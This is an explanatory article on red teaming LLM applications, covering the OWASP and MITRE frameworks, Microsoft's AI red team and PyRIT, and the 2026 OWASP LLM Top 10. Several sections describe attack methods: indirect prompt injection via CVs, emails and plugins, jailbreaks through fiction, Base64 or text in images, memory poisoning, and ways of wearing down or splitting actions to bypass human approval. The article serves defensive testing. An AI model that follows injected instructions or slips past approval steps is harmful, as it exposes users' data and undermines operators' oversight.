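# LLM red teaming in practice: the OWASP and MITRE frameworks and hands-on training

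## What LLM red teaming is and what it tests

LLM red teaming is the practice of attacking a system built on a large language model (LLM), with permission and according to a plan, to find its security and safety failures. An LLM is a program that has learned from a large amount of text to continue a text one fragment at a time. Chatbots, coding assistants and many automated office tools run on LLMs. The term "red team" comes from military exercises, and computer security later adopted it for the people who play the attacker. Its use for AI spread after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

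LLM red teaming tests for a wider range of failures than ordinary security work does. A tester may try to make a shop's chatbot disclose another customer's address, which is a conventional security breach, but may also try to make it insult a customer or invent a refund policy. The *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* (2025), from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), distinguishes between security, which concerns the system's operator, safety, which concerns its users, and trust, which is the confidence that users and partners place in it.

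Official definitions differ slightly on who does red teaming. The generative AI profile of the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes it as a structured exercise that probes an AI system for flaws, often in a controlled environment and together with the system's developers. *AI Red Teaming*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), restricts the term to evaluation by a third party. Taken literally, that restriction would exclude most of the field. When Ofcom, the British communications regulator, reviewed the practice for *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024), every major model developer claimed to red-team its own systems.

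*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) distinguishes red teaming a model alone from red teaming the whole system across its development and use. A model on its own only produces text, but inside a product it may also send email or issue refunds, so a harmless-looking error in its text can become an action.

### How it differs from other tests

A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into a computer system through flaws in its software, configuration or network. OWASP's *AI Red Teaming* contrasts gaining access to a system with getting it to act against its own constraints. An AI red teamer writes prompts, plants instructions in documents and wears down a model's restrictions over a long conversation, rather than scanning ports. The result is also less clear-cut, because a model can comply partly or only under certain conditions.

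In practice, AI red teaming and penetration testing overlap. The OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing* classes penetration testing as a separate strategy but advises teams to combine the two, because the database or tool server behind a model can have the same flaws as any other web service, and a team that only writes prompts will miss them.

A benchmark is a fixed set of prompts that evaluators give to every model, usually with automatic scoring, so that they can compare the models' scores. MLCommons, an industry and research consortium, released a trial benchmark in April 2024 with more than 43,000 prompts in 13 categories of harm. Red teamers give up that comparability, as Ofcom notes, but they can adapt their next prompt as soon as they find a weakness. According to NIST, benchmark scores may also be a poor guide to how a particular product will behave, because small changes in wording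 can alter a model's answers and real contexts of use vary far more than a test set does.

The companies that train the most capable models also test them for dangerous capabilities before release, for instance whether a model could give real help to someone planning a biological attack. Evaluators often weaken or remove the safeguards so that a refusal does not hide an ability. A red team normally leaves the safeguards in place because they are part of what it is testing. The studies that NIST cited in 2024 compared LLMs with ordinary search engines and found that the models added little to attack planning, but this result holds only for the models of that time. The two kinds of testing overlap when someone tries to get past the safeguards to reach a dangerous ability. Britain's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) was already examining both abilities and safeguards when Ofcom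 wrote.

### Why a language model is hard to secure

Most software keeps commands separate from the data they operate on. When it doesn't, attackers can get in. The classic example is SQL injection, in which text that a visitor types into a form on a badly built website runs as a command in SQL, a language for querying databases. Developers can reliably prevent this with parameterised queries, which pass the command and the visitor's text separately so that the database never executes the text.

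An LLM does not separate instructions from data. The application joins the developer's instructions, the user's question and any documents into one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model calculates which token is likely to come next. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argued in December 2025 that attackers may therefore always be able to pass off data as instructions. Developers can label the untrusted parts of a prompt, or train a model to give the developer's instructions priority. Both make an attack harder, but neither guarantees that the model won't follow instructions in the untrusted text. Filters for known attack phrases are even less effective, because an attacker can keep rewording the attack.

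David C therefore prefers to treat an LLM as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a highly privileged program that an outsider tricks into using its privileges on the outsider's behalf. He would rely mostly on ordinary code outside the model to limit what the system can do, and when the model reads text from a stranger, he would reduce its privileges to the stranger's. He bases this on how the models work rather than on measurements, and says only that the problem "may never be totally mitigated". If he is right, a successful injection is fairly predictable, so it is more useful for a tester to report what the injected text could reach than to report only that the injection worked.

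The other difficulty is variation between runs. The model produces a set of probabilities for each token, and the software usually draws from them at random, so the model may refuse a prompt on one attempt and comply with it on the next. If an attack succeeds with probability *p* on each attempt, the chance that *n* attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* at 5%, a single attempt fails 95% of the time, so one failure is weak evidence that the attack doesn't work. Twenty attempts all fail about 36% of the time, and it takes 59 attempts for the chance that they all fail to drop below 5%.

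The calculation assumes independent attempts with an unchanged prompt, but real attackers change the prompt and continue the conversation. OWASP AI Exchange warns that a model that withstands single messages may still fail later in a conversation. It asks testers to run each test several times, on the same model version and settings as the live product, and to report a rate instead of a pass or fail. The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts that meet a stated definition of success. Even a low rate may be too high where the damage would be severe, because an attacker can try again. Testers must also find a way to distinguish a model's ordinary errors from degradation that someone has caused. OWASP gives the example of a model that is right a little over 90% of the time.

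### The layers of an application

For example, an insurer might give customers a chat assistant that answers questions about their claims and can look up files and start payments.

When a customer types a question, a guardrail examines it before the model does. A guardrail is a filter or rule around the model that blocks unwanted inputs, outputs or actions, and even a deliberate misspelling can get past it. The application then adds the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions, which might tell the model to discuss only the customer's own claims. It is a mistake to rely on that instruction alone to restrict access. If no other part of the system checks whose claim is being discussed, a customer who persuades the model to ignore the instruction has removed the only control.

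Next, the application searches the insurer's files and adds the relevant passages to the model's prompt. This is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). If the search ignores access rights, the prompt can include another customer's medical report. OWASP AI Exchange counts this as a failed test even if the model doesn't use the report, because the data has already left protected storage.

The model then writes an answer, which may be false. For example, it may confidently state that the policy covers flood damage when it does not. NIST calls this confabulation and attributes it to how the models work, since they generate likely sentences, which may not be true.

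This assistant is an agent because it can also choose and carry out actions through tools. Its payment tool fails if it accepts any claim number the model passes on, including someone else's. Testers can check this without the model by sending altered requests directly to the payment service and seeing whether it rejects them.

People are the outermost layer. The insurer may require an employee to approve each payment, which is a sound control until the employee has approved so many that they stop reading the details. Testers can also probe this layer with requests that press the employee to act quickly or confuse them. OWASP divides the work on these layers into four phases: the model, its implementation, the surrounding system, and its behaviour in use.

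### The basic attacks

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. *Prompt injection*, from the Cyber Security Centre for the Isle of Man, gives the usual division into direct and indirect injection. In a direct injection, the attacker types the instructions into the chat, for example to get a car dealer's chatbot to quote a price the dealer never approved. In an indirect injection, the instructions are in content the model reads, such as a web page, an email or a support ticket. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line of text in a CV, which leads a recruitment tool to recommend the applicant for interview. The applicant has no access to the tool, and the recruiter who runs it sees nothing odd.

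A jailbreak is input that makes a model produce what its developer trained it to refuse. For example, a user might put a forbidden request inside a piece of fiction and ask the model to stay in character. People often use "jailbreak" and "prompt injection" as synonyms, and one message can be both, but a jailbreak defeats the developer's restrictions, whereas the prompt injection against the dealer's chatbot made it break a rule set by the business that deployed it. The underlying model would quote a price for anyone.

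Data poisoning means tampering with the data a model learns from or relies on. Someone who plants enough false reviews in a training set may lead the finished model to praise a bad product. In a RAG system, the attacker doesn't need to touch the training data. For example, an employee who edits the refund limit on an internal wiki page changes what the assistant tells customers from then on. Poisoned training can be hard to detect by attacking the finished model, and OWASP AI Exchange relies on performance validation to detect such lasting changes. In this validation, testers run a reference set of inputs through the model and compare its outputs with the expected ones.

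An assistant with excessive permissions can reveal sensitive data through what looks like ordinary use. If an office assistant has access to every shared folder in the company, an employee can ask it about salaries in plain language and get an answer without deceiving the model. The files were already exposed before the assistant was introduced, but finding them took effort and some idea of where to look. OWASP cites exploits of Microsoft's Copilot assistant, made public at the Black Hat USA security conference in 2024, that mostly took advantage of weak search permissions around the model rather than the model itself.

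*Adversarial Machine Learning* makes finer distinctions than these classes do. It is a voluntary taxonomy of attacks and defences that NIST wrote with contributions from industry and universities.

### OWASP and MITRE

OWASP and MITRE supply much of the vocabulary that LLM testers use. OWASP is a nonprofit whose volunteers have written open security guidance for over two decades, according to Promptfoo's *OWASP Red Teaming*. Anyone may copy and adapt its red teaming guide, even for profit, if they credit the source and share the result under the same licence. The guide lists the project's sponsors.

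OWASP reviews its papers less formally than a government agency would. Contributors comment on one another's drafts, and feedback from readers shapes later papers. OWASP presents the 2025 guide as a primer that lists techniques without working them out in full. NIST, by comparison, put its generative AI profile through a public working group, several requests for information and an editorial review board. OWASP's volunteer process is faster, which matters because the products change every few months, but it gives readers less assurance that anyone has tested a given recommendation.

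MITRE is an American not-for-profit company that runs research centres for the US government. Security teams know it for ATT&CK, a catalogue of how intruders behave in ordinary computer networks. MITRE ATLAS is the counterpart for AI systems and arranges attacks by the attacker's goals and methods. MITRE maintains it, drawing on cases and techniques that outside organisations contribute. OWASP recommends ATLAS as a starting point for working out who might attack a system and how, so the two organisations' frameworks largely complement each other.

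OWASP and MITRE cannot require anyone to use their frameworks, so companies follow them voluntarily. A company usually decides for itself how much of the material to apply, and it does not have to prove to either organisation that it follows the framework.

### Why organisations test

The plainest reason to red team an LLM is to find a failure before a customer or a criminal does. Law and policy add some pressure to do it, but less than readers might expect from the amount of official writing on the subject.

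The main federal text in the United States, NIST's generative AI profile of July 2024, is voluntary. NIST wrote it under an executive order by President Biden that President Trump revoked in January 2025, but NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page still lists it. Its passage on red teaming focuses on tests before release. Under the profile, teams can consist of experts, ordinary users, both together, or people working with an AI system, and organisations should analyse the results further before basing decisions on them. NIST is revising the parent framework, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), which now carries a notice that the White House told the agency in July 2025 to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. The profile includes false information and discriminatory output among the things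 to test for, so a later edition could well narrow the list.

The European Union has a binding rule on adversarial testing, but it applies to few companies. Under *Article 55* of the EU AI Act, providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk" must evaluate those models, which includes conducting and documenting adversarial testing. The Act presumes systemic risk when training a model took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). The duties apply from 2 August 2025, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Act in July 2026, so providers should check the wording of Article 55 in the amended text.

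The duty in Article 55 concerns the model, so it would not cover the imaginary insurer, which rents a model from one of these providers and connects it to its own files and payment system. Yet the retrieval and payment failures described above arise entirely on the insurer's side. Pressure on such a company to red team is more likely to come from a contract or a sector regulator. OWASP cites Microsoft's Customer Copyright Commitment, which makes red teaming a condition for start-ups. In Britain, the Online Safety Act requires covered online services to assess the risks of their generative AI features, and Ofcom said in 2024 that it might later recommend red teaming for these assessments. In the meantime, it advised firms not to rely on red teaming alone and to keep the option of cancelling a release if testers find too much.

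## Microsoft's red team: lessons from over 100 products

Microsoft has run a permanent AI red team since 2018. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) describes the team's methods and draws on more than 80 engagements, which the team calls operations. The products include standalone models, complete applications and Microsoft's Copilot assistants.

The team first tested older kinds of machine learning, such as image recognition. In 2020, it worked with MITRE and 11 other organisations on a list of attacks that later became MITRE ATLAS, according to Microsoft's *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025). Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, who founded the team, recalls in SC Media's *An inside look at Microsoft's AI Red Team* that the team's tools and procedures stopped working when the team got early access to GPT-4 in 2022. The testers had to reconsider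 who might attack such a system and what damage an attack could do.

The paper is Microsoft's account of its own work, and the team chose which five case studies to publish. The paper has no comparison group of similar products released without red teaming, so it cannot show how much harm the testing prevented. Its lessons are therefore the judgement of experienced practitioners, and most come without measurements.

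### The threat model

A threat model describes who might attack a system, how, and what would happen if they succeeded. Microsoft's version has five parts, which the table illustrates with one of the paper's case studies.

| Part | What the team records | The video-processing case |
|---|---|---|
| System | The model or application under test | An application that processes video with generative AI |
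| Actor | The person the testers imitate | A hostile user |
| Attack methods | The attacker's goals at each stage, the ways of reaching them and the steps that reproduce the attack | Scan the application's services, then upload a malicious video file |
| Weakness | The flaw that makes the attack possible | Server-side request forgery in an outdated component |
| Impact | The damage that follows | Access to internal resources and higher privileges |

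In server-side request forgery, an attacker gets a server to send requests on the attacker's behalf. The server is inside the company's network, so it can often reach machines that the attacker cannot. The attack in this case exploited the application's old version of FFmpeg, a common open-source program for handling video, and did not involve deceiving a model. The application's developers installed a secure version and ran it in an isolated environment without network access.

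The team describes attack methods using terms from MITRE's ATT&CK and ATLAS catalogues where it can. It keeps the weakness separate from the impact, which is useful because the same flaw can be trivial in one product and serious in another.

The actor can be someone with no hostile intent. In another case study, the testers played a distressed person who turns to a chatbot for help. The weakness is that the model's training has not prepared it to respond well, and the impact is possible harm to the person's mental health. A conventional security assessment would probably leave this scenario out because it has no intruder.

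### What to test

The paper's eight lessons cover what to test, how to attack, who should do the testing and what testing cannot achieve. The first is to find out what a system can do and where people will use it. An invented detail does little damage in a short story, but in a summary of a patient's records it could lead to the wrong treatment. Testers should therefore start from the harm a product could cause and work back to the attacks that might produce it.

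The model's abilities also determine which attacks are worth trying. For example, an attacker might hide a request in Base64, which encodes data as letters, digits and a few symbols. A small model may not be able to read it, but a more capable model may decode the request and comply. In his commentary, Siva Kumar adds that his team has found larger models easier to jailbreak, because their training makes them more inclined to follow instructions. He gives no figures, and his experience predates today's models.

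Benchmarks cannot replace red teaming because they cover only harms that someone has already defined, and new model abilities can create others. In one operation, the team tested whether a leading LLM could run a telephone scam. The testers jailbroke the model, gave it information about persuasion techniques and connected it to speech-to-text and text-to-speech software. The resulting prototype could hold a spoken conversation with a victim. A fixed set of written prompts would have missed this, because much of the danger came from combining the model with other tools.

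The team also advises testers to look for both old and new security flaws. The FFmpeg case involved an old flaw, and the main new one is indirect prompt injection, which Microsoft calls cross-domain prompt injection. The team tells developers to assume that a model which reads untrusted text may produce any output and may reveal any private information in its context. This is close to David C's view that developers should limit what a confusable model can access.

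### How to attack

Much academic research on attacking models relies on gradients, which show how small changes to an input would alter the model's output. Attackers can use them to build an adversarial suffix, a string of apparently meaningless characters that makes the model more likely to comply with a forbidden request. This takes a lot of computing power and usually requires full access to the model's internal values, which most commercial products don't give.

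Microsoft's testers report that simple methods often work as well as gradient-based ones, and sometimes better. In one case study, they tried to get a model that accepts images and text to help with illegal activities. The model usually refused when they typed the request, but often complied when they overlaid the instructions as text on an image.

The team also cites research by Giovanni Apruzzese and colleagues, who examined 100 web pages that might have been designed to evade a machine-learning phishing detector and found that attackers had used tricks such as cropping or stretching a logo. Siva Kumar says that when his team scanned jailbreak discussions on 4chan, Reddit, Discord, X and other sites, it found handwritten jailbreaks everywhere but no algorithmically generated suffixes.

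This evidence is a better guide to what attackers commonly do than to what works best. People on public forums share what is easy to copy, and a well-funded attacker has little reason to post there. The team gives no success rates for simple and gradient-based attacks on the same products, so readers cannot check what it means by "often". Still, a tester with limited time can reasonably try the simple attacks first, because far more people can carry them out.

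Simple attacks can also do serious damage when combined. In one operation, the testers used prompt injections in a language with little training data to learn about the system. They then used indirect injection to make it generate a malicious script, and ran code that extracted private data. An assessor who looked only at the model would have found the injections but missed the data theft.

### PyRIT and the use of automation

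Automation allows a team to try more attacks than people could type. Microsoft's main tool for this is PyRIT, the Python Risk Identification Tool, which began as a collection of one-off scripts and is now free, open-source software. Lopez Munoz, Minnich and colleagues (2024), in *PyRIT*, describe six components:

- Datasets hold prompts and templates, including known jailbreaks.
- Converters change a prompt before PyRIT sends it, for example by translating it, encoding it or turning it into speech.
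- Targets deliver the prompt, usually to a model, although a target can also send an email or add text to a website that a model may read.
- Scorers judge the response, either with fixed rules or with another model.
- Memory stores every exchange, with each prompt both before and after conversion.
- Orchestrators combine the other components into an attack.

In a multi-turn attack, the orchestrator has an attacking model write a message to the system under test. A scorer checks whether the reply meets the tester's objective. If it doesn't, the attacking model reads the conversation and writes another message. Scorers can be wrong, so testers need to read a sample of the conversations before they trust a success rate.

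Lopez Munoz and colleagues demonstrated PyRIT on Gandalf, a game by the security company Lakera in which players try to extract a password from a chatbot. PyRIT's attacking model, GPT-4o, obtained the passwords for the first four of ten increasingly difficult levels. This shows that the tool works, but checking for a known password is much easier than judging whether a conversation has upset someone.

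Lopez Munoz and colleagues also report that the team had used PyRIT in more than 100 operations. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* reports a little over 80 operations on more than 100 products at around the same time, so the PyRIT figure may be a number of products. The discrepancy is minor, but no outsider has audited either number.

The team's testing has since grown in scale. El País' *Neurocientíficos, militares y hasta un preso* (2026) reports that the team used PyRIT to generate over two million adversarial conversations with GPT-5 before the model's release in August 2025. The article does not report how many succeeded. If the conversations began from similar starting points, they may also overlap in what they test.

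### Who must be in the room

The team argues that people remain essential for three reasons. Some answers take specialist knowledge to judge. For example, a tester without medical training may not notice that a plausible answer about a drug is dangerous. Other answers must be judged in the context of a language and culture, since the same sentence can be harmless in one country and inflammatory in another. Testers also need emotional intelligence to judge how a real person would experience a conversation.

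The team worked with experts in psychology, sociology and medicine on the case of the distressed user. The scenarios included a person grieving for someone they had lost and a person who said they intended to self-harm. An automatic scorer could check whether the chatbot gave a helpline number, but would have more difficulty judging whether the reply was cold.

El País reports that the team includes neuroscientists, linguists, national security specialists, military veterans and a person who had been in prison. Tori Westerhoff, who runs the team's operations with Siva Kumar, studied cognitive neuroscience and has worked for intelligence and defence agencies. The members speak 17 languages, and Siva Kumar says 95% of them speak more than one. Microsoft does not disclose the team's size, so outsiders cannot tell how many products each tester handles or how deeply the team can cover any one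 language.

Testers choose the scenarios, decide what counts as harm and examine unclear results, while the PyRIT software produces variations and repeats attacks. Siva Kumar's claim that only humans can identify bias is probably too strong, since software can count some patterns, but a person still has to decide which patterns matter.

The work can also harm the people who do it. Red teamers may see far more disturbing material than most employees, because their job is to make systems produce it. The team says organisations should let testers stop when they need to and provide mental health support. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* also warns of psychological harm and reduced productivity. Neither source compares forms of support, so employers can't tell from them which measures work.

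### What testing cannot achieve

The team finds that harms such as bias are common in AI systems but difficult to measure. Answers vary between runs, testers often cannot tell why a prompt produced a particular answer, and people disagree about which answers are harmful.

One case study shows how testers can measure at least part of the problem. The team wrote prompts for an image generator that described people such as a secretary and a boss without giving their gender. It ran each prompt 50 times and labelled the people in the pictures by hand. The team needed many pictures to look for a strong tendency, because a single picture of a female secretary is not evidence of bias. The method worked here because the testers knew which stereotype they were looking for.

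The final lesson is that the work is never complete. The team borrows from the economics of computer security the principle of making an attack cost more than the attacker can gain. Because a fix can fail or create a new problem, the team recommends several rounds of testing and repair, as Microsoft carried out on its small Phi-3 models. Siva Kumar points out that even a system that always followed its rules would need further testing, because the rules will change.

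### A year of testing agents

The team has since turned to agents. In April 2025, it published a list of ways they can fail, based largely on interviews, threat modelling and its own early experience. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) revised the list after 12 months of red teaming deployed agents and added seven kinds of failure.

Two of the additions concern outside tools. A plugin's plain-language description can contain hidden instructions, and a malicious tool server can override a trusted one through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to tools. Agents that operate a screen can follow text too small for a person to notice. Misleading material early in a session can distort an agent's later decisions, and instructions that resemble part of the task can replace the agent's goal. When several agents work together,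 a compromised one can claim permissions it does not have. Agents may also reveal how they work, including which tools they have and when they must ask for approval.

Testers bypassed human approval more consistently than any other safeguard, at what Microsoft calls "very high frequency". Some wore the approver down with requests. Others split a harmful action into steps that each looked minor, or influenced the model's decision about whether to ask for approval. In several engagements, once someone had started the agent, an outside input led to a serious result such as data theft with no further human action.

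This is a problem for the insurer whose employee approves each payment. If the agent writes the summary that the employee reads, an attacker who controls the agent can make a fraudulent payment look routine. Microsoft recommends producing the summary from the actual tool request, and always requiring approval for specified actions, whether or not the model requests it.

Indirect prompt injection remained the most reliable way into a system. Testers often combined it with memory poisoning, in which the agent stores the attacker's instructions and follows them in later sessions. Many of the most damaging attacks also depended on details of the system's design. Testers often got these details just by asking the agent, which gives some further support to the claim about simple attacks.

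These findings are more useful for choosing tests than for estimating risk. Microsoft describes frequencies in words and doesn't state how many engagements the findings cover, so "high" could describe very different rates. Microsoft also says the year's work disproved some of its earlier predictions, but doesn't identify those predictions in its announcement.

### The "security theatre" objection

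In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) reviewed 104 research papers and six public red-teaming exercises, including Microsoft's testing of Bing Chat. They found no agreement on what red teaming included or how to judge its success. They argued that companies and policymakers who offered red teaming as an answer to every concern about AI safety came close to security theatre, which reassures people without making them much safer.

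Some testers with little time kept returning to risks that were easy to demonstrate and left harder ones untested. Only three of the six exercises led to specific harmful examples being published, and it was often difficult to tell whether developers had fixed the problems. None of the exercises ended in a decision to withhold the model. Feffer and colleagues suspected that internal teams might never recommend this because of conflicting interests, while outside teams might recommend it but lack the power to enforce it.

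The lack of blocked releases among these cases is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers found the cases through public reports, and a company is less likely to publish a report on a model it never released. They also acknowledged that in every case red teaming had revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. They object mainly to using red teaming as proof of safety.

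*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* also objects that companies usually test what they have already built, when it is too late to ask whether they should have built it differently. Red teaming is only for show unless companies have a process for tracking problems, fixing them and checking the fixes.

Microsoft's threat model partly addresses the complaint about vagueness by requiring testers to state what they attacked, whom they imitated and how to repeat the attack. In Microsoft's *AI testing and evaluation learnings from cybersecurity*, Westerhoff also pointed to cybersecurity's shared language of risk as a model for AI. But a common format does little for customers if the company doesn't share its completed reports. Customers can still ask a supplier some of the questions that Feffer and colleagues drew up, such as which version it tested, what level of risk it would accept and who is responsible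 for fixes.

Microsoft has also released two tools that address the complaint about timing (The Hacker News, *Microsoft Open-Sources RAMPART and Clarity to Secure AI Agents During Development*, 2026). Clarity prompts developers with questions about their assumptions before they write any code. RAMPART builds on PyRIT and lets engineers turn a red team's finding into a repeatable test to run while they develop an agent. Engineers can then check more easily whether a fix still works, but they have to write the test and act on any failure.

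Siva Kumar responds to doubts about the team's independence by saying that no high-risk system launches until its developers have resolved any serious problems the team finds. Microsoft would not tell El País whether the team had ever stopped a product, so outsiders have to take the company's word that the team can do so.

In July 2026, Microsoft announced an External Red Team Alliance, which funds 18 university laboratories and is building a network of specialists to take part in tests. Microsoft's *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* concedes that no single internal team has all the expertise that some of the most serious risks require. *Professor Emily Tseng's lab receives support through Microsoft's new AI* (Pistorius, 2026) reports that one of the gifts, to the University of Washington, was $25,000. The money comes without conditions, so the researchers can choose their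 own subjects, but it does not give them access to Microsoft's unreleased products or a say in whether the company launches them.

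## The OWASP Top 10 lists: which risks to test for

OWASP publishes two ranked lists that help testers decide what failures to look for in a system built on a language model. The Top 10 for LLM Applications covers applications in which the model is one component, such as a chatbot that answers questions from a company's documents. The Top 10 for Agentic Applications covers agents. Both are separate from OWASP's older Top 10 for web applications, but a website with a chatbot needs testing against the web list too.

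The LLM list first appeared in August 2023, and the current edition came out in early August 2026. The OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026), which maintains both lists, reported more than 10,000 downloads in the first 48 hours. The project's leaders advise developers to stop trying to build a model that can't be fooled, and instead to make sure that fooling it doesn't break anything important. David C reached much the same conclusion from how the models work. OWASP also changed its ranking method for the new edition, comparing practitioners' opinions with a large collection of incidents for the first time.

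### The ten risks

Ramdan (2025), in *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)*, a page he has since updated, suggests tests for every risk on the list, and so does HackerDNA's *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)*. Both guides come from companies that sell security testing or training. In OWASP's order, the risks are:

1. Prompt injection now includes instructions in images, audio or video, and instructions that an agent saves in its memory. A tester lists everything that enters the model's prompt, plants harmless instructions wherever an outsider could write, and checks whether the model follows them, including in later sessions.
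2. Sensitive information disclosure means that personal, confidential or secret data reaches someone who should not have it. A tester stores made-up secrets in the system and looks for them in the model's answers, in its logs and in the requests it sends to tools.
3. Excessive agency means that a model has more tools, wider permissions or more freedom to act without approval than its job requires. A tester compares what each tool can do with what the job needs. If the insurer's assistant only has to look up claims but uses a database account that can delete them, the tester has a finding before typing a prompt.
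4. Supply chain risks come from models, datasets and software that the developer got from someone else. A tester checks where each component came from, whether the developer has fixed its version and whether anyone could have replaced it. Some model files can run code as soon as a program loads them. Coding assistants also recommend software packages that don't exist, and attackers register the invented names.
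5. Data and model poisoning makes harmful behaviour part of the system. A tester alters documents or training data in a test copy, watches for changes in behaviour, and checks who could alter the originals. A clean result is weak evidence, because a planted behaviour can stay dormant until a particular phrase triggers it.
6. Unbounded consumption lets an attacker run up large bills, slow the service down or copy a model through repeated queries. A tester measures how much computation and how many tool calls a single request can cause. The client and the tester should agree a spending limit first, because the test costs real money.
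7. Misinformation is false output that is credible enough for a person or a program to act on. A tester asks questions with known answers where a mistake would do damage, then checks whether anything verifies the answer before another system uses it.
8. Hidden context exposure means that users can find out what the developer put in the prompt without meaning them to see it, such as standing instructions, tool descriptions and company policies. A tester tries to extract this text and then judges what an attacker could do with it. A password in the prompt is a serious finding, but an instruction to be polite is not.
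9. Vector and embedding weaknesses affect systems that search by meaning. Such a system converts each text into an embedding, a list of numbers, and looks for texts with similar numbers. A tester searches from one customer's account for another customer's documents and compares the number of results and the response times. These can reveal that a document exists even if the system never returns it.
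10. Improper output handling means that another program uses the model's output without checking it. A tester traces the output to every browser, database, terminal or email it reaches and checks whether any of them runs it as code. The 2026 entry adds applications that automatically load images linked in an answer, because the request for the image can carry private data to an attacker.

HackerDNA counts seven of the ten risks as familiar web security problems that attackers exploit through a new route. For example, excessive agency resembles privilege escalation, in which an intruder gains rights an account should not have. This overlap supports the OWASP AI Exchange's advice to combine red teaming with penetration testing.

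### How OWASP made the ranking

Earlier editions relied on the judgement of hundreds of practitioners. For 2026, the project also collected records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms involving AI, the project's founder, Steve Wilson, told ReversingLabs, a software security company. The team built classifiers to sort the records by risk; 6,639 records (86%) had enough detail to sort.

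The practitioners' vote makes up about 75% of the final ranking and the incidents about 25%. The project's leaders gave the vote more weight because they regard the list as a consensus, which a single unusual year of incidents could otherwise override. They consider 25% enough to change a risk's rank when opinion and incidents differ widely.

For example, suppose OWASP took a weighted average of each risk's position in the vote and its position in the incident counts. A risk that came ninth in the vote and first in the counts would score 0.75 × 9 + 0.25 × 1 = 7, so it would rise but stay well below the top.

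The same calculation does not explain why prompt injection is first. Prompt injection would have missed the top ten on incident counts alone, so it ranked eleventh at best on that measure. Even if it came first in the vote, it would score at least 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5. Sensitive information disclosure ranked similarly in the vote and the incident counts. If it was second in each, it would score 2 and overtake prompt injection. OWASP may therefore have combined scores rather than positions, so that a large lead in the vote still counted, or used its own judgement to keep prompt injection first. ReversingLabs reports that the 75/25 balance determined every position, but gives no formula.

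Leaving out the 1,075 records that the team could not sort may also skew the count. If reports about some risks tend to be vaguer than others, those risks' share will be too low. Classifier errors could have a similar effect.

### Why prompt injection is still first

OWASP says there are few prompt injection incidents because companies defend against them, which it calls a "defense effect". Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* quotes OWASP's report: "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), from Invicti, which sells security testing software, takes the low count to mean that the defences are working.

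The explanation is plausible, but the count alone cannot confirm it, because gaps in reporting would produce the same result. Vulnerability databases mostly list flaws in widely used products. If someone tricks the insurer's own chatbot, the insurer can fix the problem privately, and nobody has to report it. Jericho (2015), in *SQLi Disclosures and the Last Five Years (Transparent Statistics)*, made a similar objection to headlines about a surge in SQL injection. The figures came from CVE, a public list of software flaws that is not guaranteed to include every disclosed flaw.

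How the team sorted incidents could also lower the count. In June 2025, an attack called EchoLeak showed that a single email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak private data without the victim clicking on anything. The attack began with prompt injection and ended with sensitive information disclosure. If a classifier assigns each incident to one risk, the count for prompt injection depends on whether it sorts by cause or by damage.

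Some of OWASP's own statements are hard to reconcile with a strong defence effect. According to HackerDNA, OWASP says there is no reliable way to prevent prompt injection. Wilson told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their techniques faster than models are learning to detect them. Companies may still limit what a model can do after an injection, so that many injections succeed without causing anything worth reporting. But companies also work hard to protect sensitive data, and disclosure of that data ranks high in both the incident counts and the vote.

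Researchers would need to compare attempted and successful attacks on similar systems with different defences to test this explanation properly, but incident databases don't record failed attempts. Red teams can count their own failed attempts, and Microsoft's testers found indirect prompt injection the most reliable way into the agents they attacked. This supports ranking prompt injection high, although it doesn't explain why so few incidents reach public databases. Testers have good reason to look for prompt injection early, and the low incident count is not evidence that a client's defences work.

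By contrast, voters ranked misinformation near the bottom, but it came near the top of the incident counts, and it rose from ninth to seventh. Mend.io's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* suggests that security practitioners are used to looking for attackers, while in these incidents the model was just wrong. In Invicti's example, a coding assistant reports a serious flaw that doesn't exist, and an engineer spends three hours looking for it.

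Reporting bias may inflate the count of misinformation incidents, because anyone can notice and publicise a chatbot's false answer, whereas it often takes an expert to recognise a prompt injection. Mend.io also concludes that failures without an attacker are the most expensive, but a count of incidents does not measure cost. The count is still a good reason for red teams to test ordinary questions as well as hostile ones.

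For excessive agency, the vote and the incident count largely matched, and the risk rose from sixth to third. Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity, which supports the project, said in OWASP's announcement that the two matched most clearly for this risk. That makes its rank easier to defend than prompt injection's. But the vote and the incident count are not fully independent, because voters may have read about the same incidents before voting.

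Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, disputes the ranking. He told ReversingLabs that an AI system needs enough agency to find and repair its own faults, so restricting it could make it less secure. He also expects companies to respond to the list by adding more approval steps, which cannot cover everything an agent might do. Microsoft's experience of bypassing human approval partly supports this concern. But the insurer's assistant can report a fault without permission to delete claims, so removing that permission would hardly hinder it.

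### What changed from 2025

Only prompt injection and sensitive information disclosure kept their ranks from the 2025 edition. OWASP's identifiers include the rank, so the other eight identifiers now refer to different risks.

| Identifier | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| LLM01 | Prompt injection | Prompt injection |
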